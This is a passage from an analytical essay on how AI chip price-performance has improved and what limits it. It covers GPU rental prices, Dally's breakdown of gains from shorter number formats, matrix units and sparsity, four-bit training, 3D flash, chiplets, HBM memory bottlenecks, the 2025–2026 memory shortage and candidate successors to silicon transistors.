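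Rental prices also vary a lot between sellers and types of contract. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training image generators, gives average H100 prices across Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026. The average was $10.08 an hour at standard rates but $2.87 for spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, well above the $2.74 for transactions. A price trend is therefore meaningful only if it tracks one type of price.

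The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply after years of seemingly insatiable demand.

It is harder to tell whether the purchase trend has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still puts it at 49% a year, but the data behind that figure end in 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete. To stay on the fitted line, the average dollar spent in the last quarter of 2026 would have to buy about 3.2 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. The GB300 offers only 2.33 times as much, so staying on the line would require large sales of better-value chips, such as Google's or possibly Nvidia's new Rubin generation. For renters, performance per dollar clearly fell between late 2025 and September 2026.

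### Ordinary processors

Epoch AI's 2022 study cites an estimate by the research group AI Impacts that the price-performance of ordinary processors, or CPUs, had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940. That is 35% a year, about the same as for GPUs at 32 bits. This rate is probably too high for recent years, because Coyle and Hampton found that progress had slowed by the mid-2010s.

Renting CPUs has become more expensive too. In September, the cloud company Nebius announced that from 1 October it would charge 25% more per hour for AMD's Genoa processors, which date from 2022, and about 41% more for the memory that goes with them. Its GPU prices would rise by 17% to 21% (钛媒体, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*).

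### Growth that does not come from cheaper hardware

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If price-performance grows 49% a year, spending must grow about 68% a year to account for the rest of that growth.

The price of using AI has fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Hardware that improves by 49% a year would reduce the price by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Better algorithms, smaller models, more efficient software and lower profit margins would have to account for the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7.

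Prices can also differ widely at the same moment, even when everyone has access to similar hardware. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In September 2026, the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

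## Where the recent gains come from

Since transistors have hardly got cheaper, much of the recent gain in AI chips' price-performance must come from how designers use them. Designers have made chips calculate using numbers with fewer bits, do more arithmetic per instruction and skip multiplications by zero. They have also built larger chips that draw more power. Most of these methods can yield a few more doublings at best.

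### Dally's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the best-known breakdown of these gains in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He compared the company's K20X chip of 2012, which performed about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs up to 4,000 trillion. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he added the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
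|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one chip | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Dally attributes only a 2.5- or 3-fold gain to manufacturing, even though the process went from 28nm to 5nm in the first comparison and from 28nm to 4nm in the second.

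The Next Platform divides the same thousandfold gain differently, into factors of 2.5 for manufacturing, 4 for precision and about 100 for architecture. Its figure for precision seems to differ from Dally's because it counts only the fourfold shortening of numbers, from 32 bits to 8. Dally squares the four because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

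Published chip speeds suggest that manufacturing deserves more credit than Dally gives it. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 17 times as fast as the K20X. Using 8-bit numbers and special circuits for matrices multiplies its speed by another 30, and skipping zeros doubles that. The factor of 17 is close to Epoch AI's fixed-precision trend of 36% a year, or a factor of 22 in ten years. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes that trend partly to rising transistor counts.

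The H100 has about 11 times as many transistors as the K20X and uses three times as much power, but Dally's list includes neither increase. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he said he judged manufacturing by performance per watt. His figure of 2.5 is therefore the gain in energy efficiency, and leaves out the space that denser processes freed for more arithmetic circuits. Khan and Mann estimate that a transistor cost about half as much at 5nm as at 28nm, so 11 times as many would still cost nearly six times as much.

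There is independent support for the view that a newer process by itself now adds little. *Defying Moore* models what would happen if a company moved the same AI chip design from 12nm to 3nm. Suppose that a program spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% moving data to and from memory, and 10% on small tasks that can't keep the chip busy. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, the small tasks perhaps 2.6 times, and memory no faster:

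speed-up = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

Three generations would traditionally be expected to bring an eightfold gain. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic for real products, since new chips usually come with faster memory.

### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

A chip multiplies two numbers much as a child does long multiplication. It multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 of these one-bit products, and two 32-bit numbers need 1,024. Addition handles each bit only once, so its cost grows in proportion to the length. Dally's figures for a 45nm process show the difference:

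| Operation | Energy, picojoules | Area, square micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |

Making integers four times as long raises the energy of a multiplication about 16-fold, but that of an addition only about threefold.

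A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. To multiply two of them, the chip multiplies the digits and merely adds the exponents. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits and a 16-bit number has 11, so multiplying 32-bit numbers takes (24/11)² = 4.8 times as many one-bit products. A 32-bit multiplier takes up 4.7 times the area of a 16-bit one.

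This saving has almost run out. Nvidia's 4-bit format has two significant binary digits, so a multiplication needs only four one-bit products, compared with 121 at 16 bits. The chip still has to add the results, and it keeps the running total in a longer format so that rounding errors don't build up. It also has to move the numbers, which uses energy in proportion to their length. In an experimental AI chip built by Dally's team, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, so eliminating that energy use would not quite have doubled the chip's efficiency. Dally counts the step from 8 bits to 4 as a twofold gain, not a fourfold one.

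### Training with four bits

Four bits can represent at most 16 different values. Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, works for neural networks because each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that stretches or shrinks the available values to fit the group. Capping extreme values also helps. If a few numbers lie as far out as 0.8 but nearly all lie within 0.2 of zero, a chip can treat the outliers as 0.2 and space its 16 values four times as closely. Dally says a well-chosen cut-off makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

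Nvidia used a 4-bit number format to train language models with billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns) on several trillion tokens, or pieces of words. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that their accuracy was comparable to that of models trained with 8 bits.

But not every part of a model can be trained at four bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. With their best method, the final training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it for the larger. They kept the last 15% of each network at 16 bits. When they used four bits throughout, the 8-billion-parameter model's training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Earlier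 work had trained small models without any 16-bit layers, so small, short experiments can miss this kind of failure.

Those 16-bit layers limit the overall speed-up. If 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and every layer has the same amount of work, keeping 15% of the layers at 16 bits reduces the speed-up from 4 to 1/(0.15 + 0.85/4), or about 2.8.

The penalty may also matter more as models grow. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, fitted this formula for the loss L:

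L = [A × (ρ_N × N)^(−α) + B × (ρ_D × D)^(−β)]^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Short formats reduce the effective size of each, through ρ_N and ρ_D. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants. ε_f and ε_b are the errors that rounding causes when the model makes predictions and when training corrects it, and they stay the same however large N and D become. Most earlier formulas of this kind had no ε terms, which implied that developers could make up for short formats with a bigger model or more data.

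A one-parameter example shows how such an error can persist. Suppose the ideal value is 0.25, the loss is the squared distance from it, and the format allows only 0 and 1. Training keeps a precise copy of the parameter and rounds it for each calculation. When the rounded value is 0, the correction pushes the copy up, and when it is 1, the correction pushes the copy down three times as hard. However long training continues, the rounded value keeps switching between the two, spending three-quarters of the time at 0 and the rest at 1. The average loss is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.19, three times the loss from staying at 0.

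Kim and colleagues' formula predicts that the best precision rises with the training budget. If so, the largest training runs would gain the least from using numbers with very few bits. But their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to the largest models is a long extrapolation.

### Below four bits

Experiments with even shorter formats have had mixed results. A parameter with three possible values carries log2(3), or 1.58, bits. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) reports that directly adapting existing models to this format worked less well as model size increased, and proposes an extra round of training to fix the problem. In *pQuant* (2026), 1-bit and 1.58-bit models stayed measurably worse than 16-bit ones at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. Adding some 8-bit components nearly closed the gap, which suggests that very short formats work best when combined with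 longer ones.

*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that, for a fixed amount of memory, models do better with more parameters and fewer bits per parameter. This helps when memory is the bottleneck, but it doesn't reduce the time spent on arithmetic. A model with half the bits per parameter and twice as many parameters needs twice as many multiplications, so if halving the bits doubles the chip's speed, the arithmetic takes just as long.

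Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is down to a single bit. If each halving doubles the speed, those two would give a factor of four, equal to three and a half years of growth at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. If speed rose with the square of the saving, they would give a factor of 16, or about seven years of growth. Even a factor of four would be hard to reach for data movement, because scale factors bring NVFP4 to 4.5 bits per number. A 1-bit format with the same scale factors would use 1.5 bits, a third as much.

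Dally doesn't regard one bit per value as a strict limit, because a code can store values in less than one bit each on average when some are much more common than others. This saves memory, but a chip would normally have to decode the values before calculating with them. He also sees promise in logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition and have a maximum error of 9% at four bits, compared with 13% for floating point. But they are awkward to add and have had little commercial success. He expects whatever follows four bits to be harder than the move from 32 to 16, but still sees "room for a bunch of doublings".

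### Matrix units

Before a chip can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules on a GPU in a 45nm process. A single multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules, so the preparation uses about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

Nvidia reduced this waste by adding instructions that do more at once. With a single instruction, its tensor cores multiply two four-by-four matrices and add the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Neural networks consist largely of such calculations.

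| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic, picojoules | Total energy per operation, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Multiply and add four pairs | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Multiply and add four-by-four grids | 128 | 110 | 1.1 |

Energy per operation falls by a factor of 14, close to the 12.5 in Dally's breakdown. He estimates that overhead in current GPUs is about 11%, so eliminating it would further improve efficiency by only about an eighth.

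### Zeros, size and power

Many parameters in a trained network are so close to zero that developers can remove them without much effect. This is hard to exploit in hardware when the zeros are scattered at random, and Dally spent four or five years on the problem after showing in 2015 that most connections could be removed. Nvidia's solution, introduced with the A100, requires two of every four parameters to be zero. The developer removes the two closest to zero and retrains the rest to compensate. The chip stores the remaining parameters with their positions and does half the multiplications.

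Nvidia's headline speeds include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The H100 is advertised at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but it performs only 2,000 trillion on a model that hasn't been pruned. Keeping only one parameter in four would allow another doubling. Dally says, in an account republished by StatNano (2023), that developers can prune half or more of the neurons in some networks with no loss of accuracy. But each further doubling requires removing half of the remaining parameters, and eventually developers will remove some that the network needs.

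Making chips larger does little for price-performance, because doubling the silicon doubles the work a chip can do but also about doubles the cost of making it. Nvidia's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon that the company calls one GPU. Each piece is near the maximum area that lithography machines can print at once, about 860 square millimetres. The machines TSMC plans to adopt in 2030 print half that area at a time, which will make very large single pieces harder to produce.

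Higher power raises the speed a buyer gets for the purchase price. According to Dally's 2024 slides, performance rose 5,000-fold in twelve years but energy efficiency only 1,250-fold, so power must have risen fourfold. Buyers have had good reason to accept this because electricity costs much less than the chip. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $2,800 at 8 cents each, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. At ten times the power, the electricity would cost $28,000, slightly more than an H100, and removing the heat would be much harder.

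### Whether specialisation has a ceiling

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialised chips depend on better transistors more than their designers tend to admit. They used data sheets for about 2,600 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should be from its transistors alone. Dividing the actual improvement by this estimate gives the gain from better design.

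| Task | Total improvement in speed | Return from better design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| Graphics on GPUs | 13 to 16 times | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
| Decoding video on dedicated chips | Up to 64 times | Less than 1 for the fastest chips |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | Up to 24 times | Up to 6 times |

Moving Bitcoin mining from ordinary processors to dedicated chips brought an enormous one-time gain. After that, miners were running the same calculation on better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff write in Computer Architecture Today that "optimization gains are non-recurring." There are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a given number of transistors.

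Neural networks gained the most from better chip design, perhaps because the field was young and people were still changing the calculation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that image recognition would speed up by only another 2.1 to 3.4 times, assuming that 5nm would be the last process. Nvidia's peak speed then rose 15-fold between a 2018 chip and the 5nm H100. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the forecast covered a different kind of chip and measured actual programs rather than peak speed. Still, the gap suggests that AI had more room for specialisation than Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected, largely because developers found that their models still worked with shorter numbers and more zeros.

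GPUs may still be able to improve somewhat without better transistors. *Defying Moore* also describes a 12nm design that beats the 7nm A100 and the 5nm H100 in simulation, partly by leaving out hardware that AI doesn't need, such as circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. But removing unneeded circuits is another gain that designers can make only once.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, are more optimistic because they also count better software and algorithms. In their best-known example, a Python program that multiplies two large matrices takes about seven hours. Rewritten to suit the processor, it takes less than half a second on the same machine, which is more than 60,000 times as fast. AI software is already much better optimized, but it still improves. Dally reports that six months of software tuning made the H100 two and a half to three times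 as fast on a standard set of AI benchmarks.

Such gains help users, but they don't raise price-performance measured by peak speed, and tuning can't take a program past that peak. Better algorithms can go further by reducing the number of operations a task needs. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff ask how much faster hardware can do a given calculation, while Leiserson and colleagues allow the calculation to change. Even Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

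In 2024 Dally expected about another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better number formats, more zeros and less data movement. That would sustain gains of 49% a year for a little under six years. His team has built a small 5nm test chip that performs nearly 100 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's efficiency. But it reached that efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where it presumably runs close to its minimum clock speed of 152 megahertz, compared with a maximum of 1,760. Doing the same work at a twelfth of the speed takes twelve times as much silicon, so most of that energy saving may not save money.

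## Stacking chips and memory in three dimensions

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat silicon chips when those reached their limits, and manufacturers now stack circuits in several ways. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, has hundreds of layers of cells on one chip. AI chips sit beside stacks of memory chips, and some processors consist of several joined pieces of silicon. Stacking has made each component much cheaper only in flash.

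### Why flash memory went vertical

A flash cell is a transistor that can hold charge in a layer between its gate and its channel. The charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and it stays in place for years without power.

For decades, manufacturers made flash cheaper by shrinking flat cells. According to Kioxia's *What is the 3D Flash Memory “BiCS FLASH™”?*, the company got as far as a 15nm process. At that size, cells were so close together that they disturbed one another, and each held so few electrons that a tiny leak could change the data. Tanaka, Kido and colleagues (2007) predicted in *Bit Cost Scalable Technology with Punch and Plug Process* that the cost of a bit would soon start to rise, because each new process raised manufacturing costs faster than it shrank the cells. They worked at Toshiba, whose memory business later became Kioxia.

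Other researchers had already built one flat layer of cells on top of another. But every layer needed its own fine lithography and its own control transistors, and each could introduce defects. A simple formula for the cost per bit with n layers is

(C_f + n × C_v) × (1 + A × (n − 1)) / (n × Y^n)

where C_f is the cost of everything the layers share, C_v is the cost of one layer, A is the extra chip area that each added layer requires, and Y is the share of chips that survive the making of one layer. Suppose that C_f and C_v are equal, A is 5% and Y is 95%. Two layers then reduce the cost per bit by 17% and three by 19%. Four layers save only 16%, and eight cost 9% more than one. Tanaka and colleagues' own estimate also stopped falling at about three layers.

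They solved this by forming the cells in all the layers at once. The factory first deposits alternating plain sheets of conductor and insulator. A single lithography step marks out a grid of holes, and an etching machine drills them through the whole stack. The factory then coats the inside of each hole with a charge-storing film and adds a column of silicon as the channel. Each conducting sheet forms a cell where it surrounds a column, so a stack with 100 conducting sheets has about 100 cells in every hole. *3D NAND Flash Based on Planar Cells* (2017) explains that the number of processing steps is roughly independent of the number of layers.

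Stacking flash cells vertically allowed manufacturers to use larger features. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) gives feature sizes of 30 to 50 nanometres for vertical flash, compared with 10 to 15 for the last flat generation. If F is the smallest feature size and n is the number of layers, a flat cell takes up about 4F² of chip area and a vertical one 6F²/n. At 15 nanometres, a flat cell covers 900 square nanometres. At 50 nanometres, each vertical column of cells covers 15,000, so 17 layers are enough to match the flat chip's density, and more layers increase it.

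### What happened to the cost of a bit

Samsung (2013) began mass-producing vertical flash memory with up to 24 layers after nearly ten years of research. SemiWiki estimated that Micron's 32-layer chip cost 25% less per bit than the company's 16nm flat flash, even though many of the new chips were defective. Some analysts had thought vertical flash would need 48 layers to match the cost of flat flash.

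Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?*, estimate that density then rose by 30% a year and the cost per bit fell by about 21% a year. That decline is within the 20% to 30% a year that the cost per transistor fell while conventional scaling worked.

Vertical flash is the best modern example of the replacement argument. Companies expected the limit, paid for a successor and were selling it before the old technology had stalled for long. But the cost per bit fell more slowly with the successor. In Tanaka and colleagues' chart, the cost per bit of flat flash fell by 40% a year, halving every 1.4 years, while that of vertical flash halved every 2.9 years.

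Even without defects, each added layer saves less than the one before. When the layers share most of the processing, the cost per bit is roughly C_f/n + C_v, where C_f is the cost of the shared steps, n is the number of layers, and C_v is the cost of adding one layer. The cost per bit therefore can't fall below C_v. If the shared steps cost 50 times as much as a layer, going from 24 layers to 100 halves the cost per bit, but going from 200 to 400 reduces it by only 10%.

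Deep holes are also hard to etch evenly. According to Patel and colleagues, manufacturers in 2023 could etch through at most about 128 layers at once, making holes 70 times as deep as they were wide. They build taller chips from several stacks, etching each one separately. Samsung's flash with more than 400 layers has three stacks, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 400단 넘은 10세대 V낸드 공개*. Each extra stack repeats some of the most expensive steps, which loses some of the savings from etching all the layers at once. SK Hynix reportedly chose 375 layers for its next product instead of 400 because 400 would have been harder to mass-produce, according to Zhong (2026), in *SK 海力士 V10 NAND 采用 375 层堆叠设计，2026 年内量产*.

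The density of flash memory is still rising quickly. In February 2027, Samsung will present a chip with more than 500 layers that stores 42 gigabits per square millimetre (Downing, 2026, *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February*). Density also depends on more than the number of layers. Kioxia's 332-layer chip stores just over 29 gigabits per square millimetre, which makes it denser than Samsung's 400-layer chip (Shilov, 2026, *Kioxia and Sandisk sample world's densest 3D NAND*).

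imec's *NAND flash, industry’s primary storage technology* cites a projection of about 1,000 layers and 100 gigabits per square millimetre by 2030. Reaching it affordably will require thinner layers, which bring back the interference and leaking charge that stopped flat cells. imec, a Belgian research centre, expects the density of this design to level off eventually. By 2023 Micron already expected its cost per bit to fall by only a low-to-mid-teens percentage each year.

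### Why processors gain less

Flash layers can share one pattern because they are all alike. Each processor layer needs its own arrangement of transistors and wires, so a second layer costs nearly as much as the first. Fast transistors also need a silicon crystal with few flaws, while flash works with the lower-quality silicon that a factory can deposit inside a hole. Manufacturers therefore usually add a logic layer by bonding on another finished chip or wafer.

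Some designs build one transistor directly above another and share part of the processing, which could make each transistor somewhat cheaper. These savings are hard to estimate before anyone has mass-produced the design. Macha and Rahman (2017) had to make assumptions about how complex each manufacturing step would be when they modelled the cost of their own stacked transistors in *Cost Modeling and Projection for Stacked Nanowire Fabric*.

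Defects make stacking more expensive because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Suppose each layer costs $100 to make and 80% of layers work. If the factory bonds untested layers, 64% of two-layer stacks (0.8 × 0.8) and 41% of four-layer stacks work. If it tests the chips first, it can discard the bad ones, but some bonds still fail. The table uses an assumed bond success rate of 98% for tested chips and leaves out the cost of testing and bonding.

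| Arrangement | Cost per layer in a working product |
|---|---|
| One layer | $125 |
| Two untested layers | $156 |
| Four untested layers | $244 |
| Two tested layers | $128 |
| Four tested layers | $133 |

Even in the better case, a stack with twice as many transistors costs slightly more than twice as much. It improves price-performance only if the shorter wires between layers make the stack more than twice as fast as a single layer.

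Heat makes it difficult to stack processors. Suppose each layer gives off 50 watts per square centimetre. A cooler on top of two layers then has to remove 100, about as much as the hottest processors gave off when clock speeds stopped rising. Four layers would give off 200, and heat from the lower layers would have to pass through the upper ones. Without better cooling, each layer has to run more slowly, so the buyer gets less computing from each transistor. Flash memory mostly avoids this problem because it uses only a small fraction of its cells at a time and the rest need no power.

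### Building processors from smaller pieces

Manufacturers can save money by dividing a large processor into smaller pieces, called chiplets, and mounting them side by side. If defects are scattered at random, the share of chips with no defects is e^(−D × area), where D is the number of defects per unit area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips have no defects, compared with 82% of chips a quarter of that size. A factory that tests the small chips and combines four good ones spends 45% less on silicon per working processor.

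Splitting a large processor into smaller chips saves less than the higher yield alone would suggest. The pieces need extra circuits to communicate, assembly costs money, and manufacturers can already make many faulty large chips usable by switching off the defective parts. Splitting does let designers make some pieces with an older, cheaper process, which suits SRAM because its cells have hardly shrunk in newer processes. But once the pieces are small, dividing them further saves little.

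Bonding finished chips or wafers face to face allows many more connections than mounting them side by side. AMD sells processors with an extra SRAM chip bonded to them, and Samsung makes the control circuits for its 400-layer flash on a separate wafer. Manufacturers can then make each part with the process that suits it best.

### Why AI chips wait for memory

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters it uses from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters of four bits each, or 50 gigabytes. The memory beside a leading AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips with vertical wires running through them. Eight stacks of the newest type, HBM4, supply about 16,400 gigabytes a second, based on figures in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).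 At that rate, reading the parameters once takes 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic, two operations per parameter, takes 0.02 milliseconds on a chip that performs 10^16 operations per second.

The chip can serve many users at once, producing a token for each of them every time it reads the parameters. But it also has to read stored data about each user's conversation, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this data can take up nearly as much memory as the model. Reading a prompt requires less data from memory per operation because the chip can process many tokens together. For the model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that writing a response requires about 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading the prompt.

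Memory has long improved more slowly than processors. Ma and Patterson of Google calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

HBM stacks sit around the edge of the processor. Doubling the width of a square processor quadruples its area but only doubles the perimeter available for stacks. Taller stacks don't solve this. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) points out that an HBM4 stack reaches its full nominal bandwidth with four memory chips, so adding more chips increases capacity and cost but not bandwidth.

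Placing memory on top of the processor would provide more room for connections but make it harder to remove heat and deliver power. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, which would suit the writing phase because that phase needs little arithmetic. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a liquid-cooled design in which the memory chips stand on edge. With connections that engineers can make today, it would supply 2.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8.9 for HBM beside the processor.

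Flash could help hold larger models. Ma and Patterson compare a proposed stack of high-bandwidth flash with one of HBM4. The flash stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and supply data as fast, but take much longer to start responding. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit a model's parameters better than data that changes with every token. The stack could use up to 80 watts, twice as much as HBM, and *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) warns that this could cause overheating.

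### The slowdown in working memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers. Each DRAM chip still has only one layer of cells, and HBM stacks finished chips. Each layer therefore costs at least as much as an ordinary DRAM chip, and HBM doesn't get the savings that made flash cheap.

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that the price of DRAM fell by about 36% a year over six decades, halving every year and a half. From 2010 onwards it fell by only 12% to 15% a year, depending on the dataset, halving every four or five years. The capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple in three to six years, but according to Ma and Patterson, quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten years. In 2023, Micron was aiming to cut DRAM costs by a high single-digit percentage each year. At 8% a year, costs would take more than eight years to halve.

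HBM was getting more expensive even before the current shortage. Ma and Patterson report that a gigabyte of capacity and a unit of bandwidth each cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while a gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 54% of its 2022 price by 2025. They attribute the increase to the difficulty of making taller stacks and denser chips, but soaring demand for AI chips may also have raised prices. Their source is a bank report from 2024, so its figures for 2025 were forecasts. Firm evidence is scarce because HBM makers sell under confidential contracts, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* explains.

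### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices then rose sharply. In August 2026, TechSpot cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that they had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024, and charts showing them back at 2007 levels. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold in a year.

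Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects prices to rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for flash in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the firm's DRAM forecasts for 2027, with quarterly increases shrinking to between 0% and 5% by the second half. If these forecasts hold, DRAM will be 19% to 51% more expensive at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026.

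Supply may get worse before it improves. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year, with demand exceeding supply beyond 2030. He has an incentive to say so, because buyers who believe him may sign long contracts at high prices.

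Expensive memory leaves less money for processors. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by 50%. If so, their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%.

Most of the price increase looks temporary, because manufacturing costs have not risen nearly as much. In its 2026 financial year, Micron made an operating profit of $101.2 billion on revenue of $133.2 billion. It could have sold everything for a quarter of the price and still covered its operating costs. These profits give manufacturers a strong reason to build factories, although new factories take years to start production.

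The memory industry has often swung between shortage and glut. In July 2023, manufacturers had so much unsold flash that they were cutting production and delaying investment. Patel and colleagues warned that these cutbacks could lead to a shortage in about a year and a half. The price increase also looks larger when measured from the start of 2024, soon after that glut, than it would from a normal year.

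The slowdown in DRAM, by contrast, began more than a decade before the shortage, and new factories won't reverse it. If the price of DRAM returned to its early-2024 level in 2030 and then fell by 8% a year, it would not halve until 2038.

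## Technologies that might replace the silicon transistor

Stacking has done little to make processors cheaper, so the replacement argument still depends on finding a successor to the silicon transistor. The American chip industry began searching for one in 2005. Its research programme aimed to demonstrate devices that could replace the silicon switch by about 2020, according to *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* (Bernstein, Cavin and colleagues, 2010). As of 2026, silicon transistors still do nearly all of the world's computing.

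### What a successor must do

A device that beats the silicon transistor in one respect may still be unable to replace it. Nikonov and Young (2013), in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, set out the basic conditions a replacement must meet. Each device's output must be strong enough to switch the next device and must not disturb the first device's input. Combinations of devices must be able to perform every logical operation. The devices must also work at room temperature and tolerate small variations in manufacturing. Comparing size, speed and energy use with silicon's is worthwhile only for devices that meet these conditions.

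According to slides from imec (2011), a successor to the silicon transistor has to outperform the silicon available when it launches, at the same cost or less. Suppose a new transistor is twice as fast as silicon but takes up 25% more area, on a wafer that costs 50% more. Price-performance then improves by only about 7% (2 / (1.25 × 1.5) ≈ 1.07).

Factories must also make the device almost perfectly. For half of all chips with 10 billion transistors to have no defects, no more than about one transistor in 14 billion can be defective. Spare circuits relax this requirement, but not enough to make a device practical if one in a thousand is defective.

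A new switch that performs the same logic as a transistor can run existing software, but a new way of computing usually needs new programs, so it has to improve on transistors enough to justify writing them.

### Comparing switches on energy and delay

Nikonov and Young, who worked at Intel, estimated how well each of 15 devices would add two 32-bit numbers if manufacturers could build it with 15-nanometre features. The last column of the table shows how many additions a square centimetre of circuitry could do each second without giving off more than 10 watts.

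| Device | Delay, picoseconds | Energy, femtojoules | Additions per second, 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, high performance | 84 | 2.48 | 4.0 |
| Silicon, low power | 31,331 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Best tunnelling transistor | 138 | 0.59 | 8.6 |
| Graphene junction | 110 | 15.49 | 0.65 |
| Spin-wave device (magnetic) | 12,084 | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| Domain-wall device (magnetic) | 112,820 | 50 | 0.13 |

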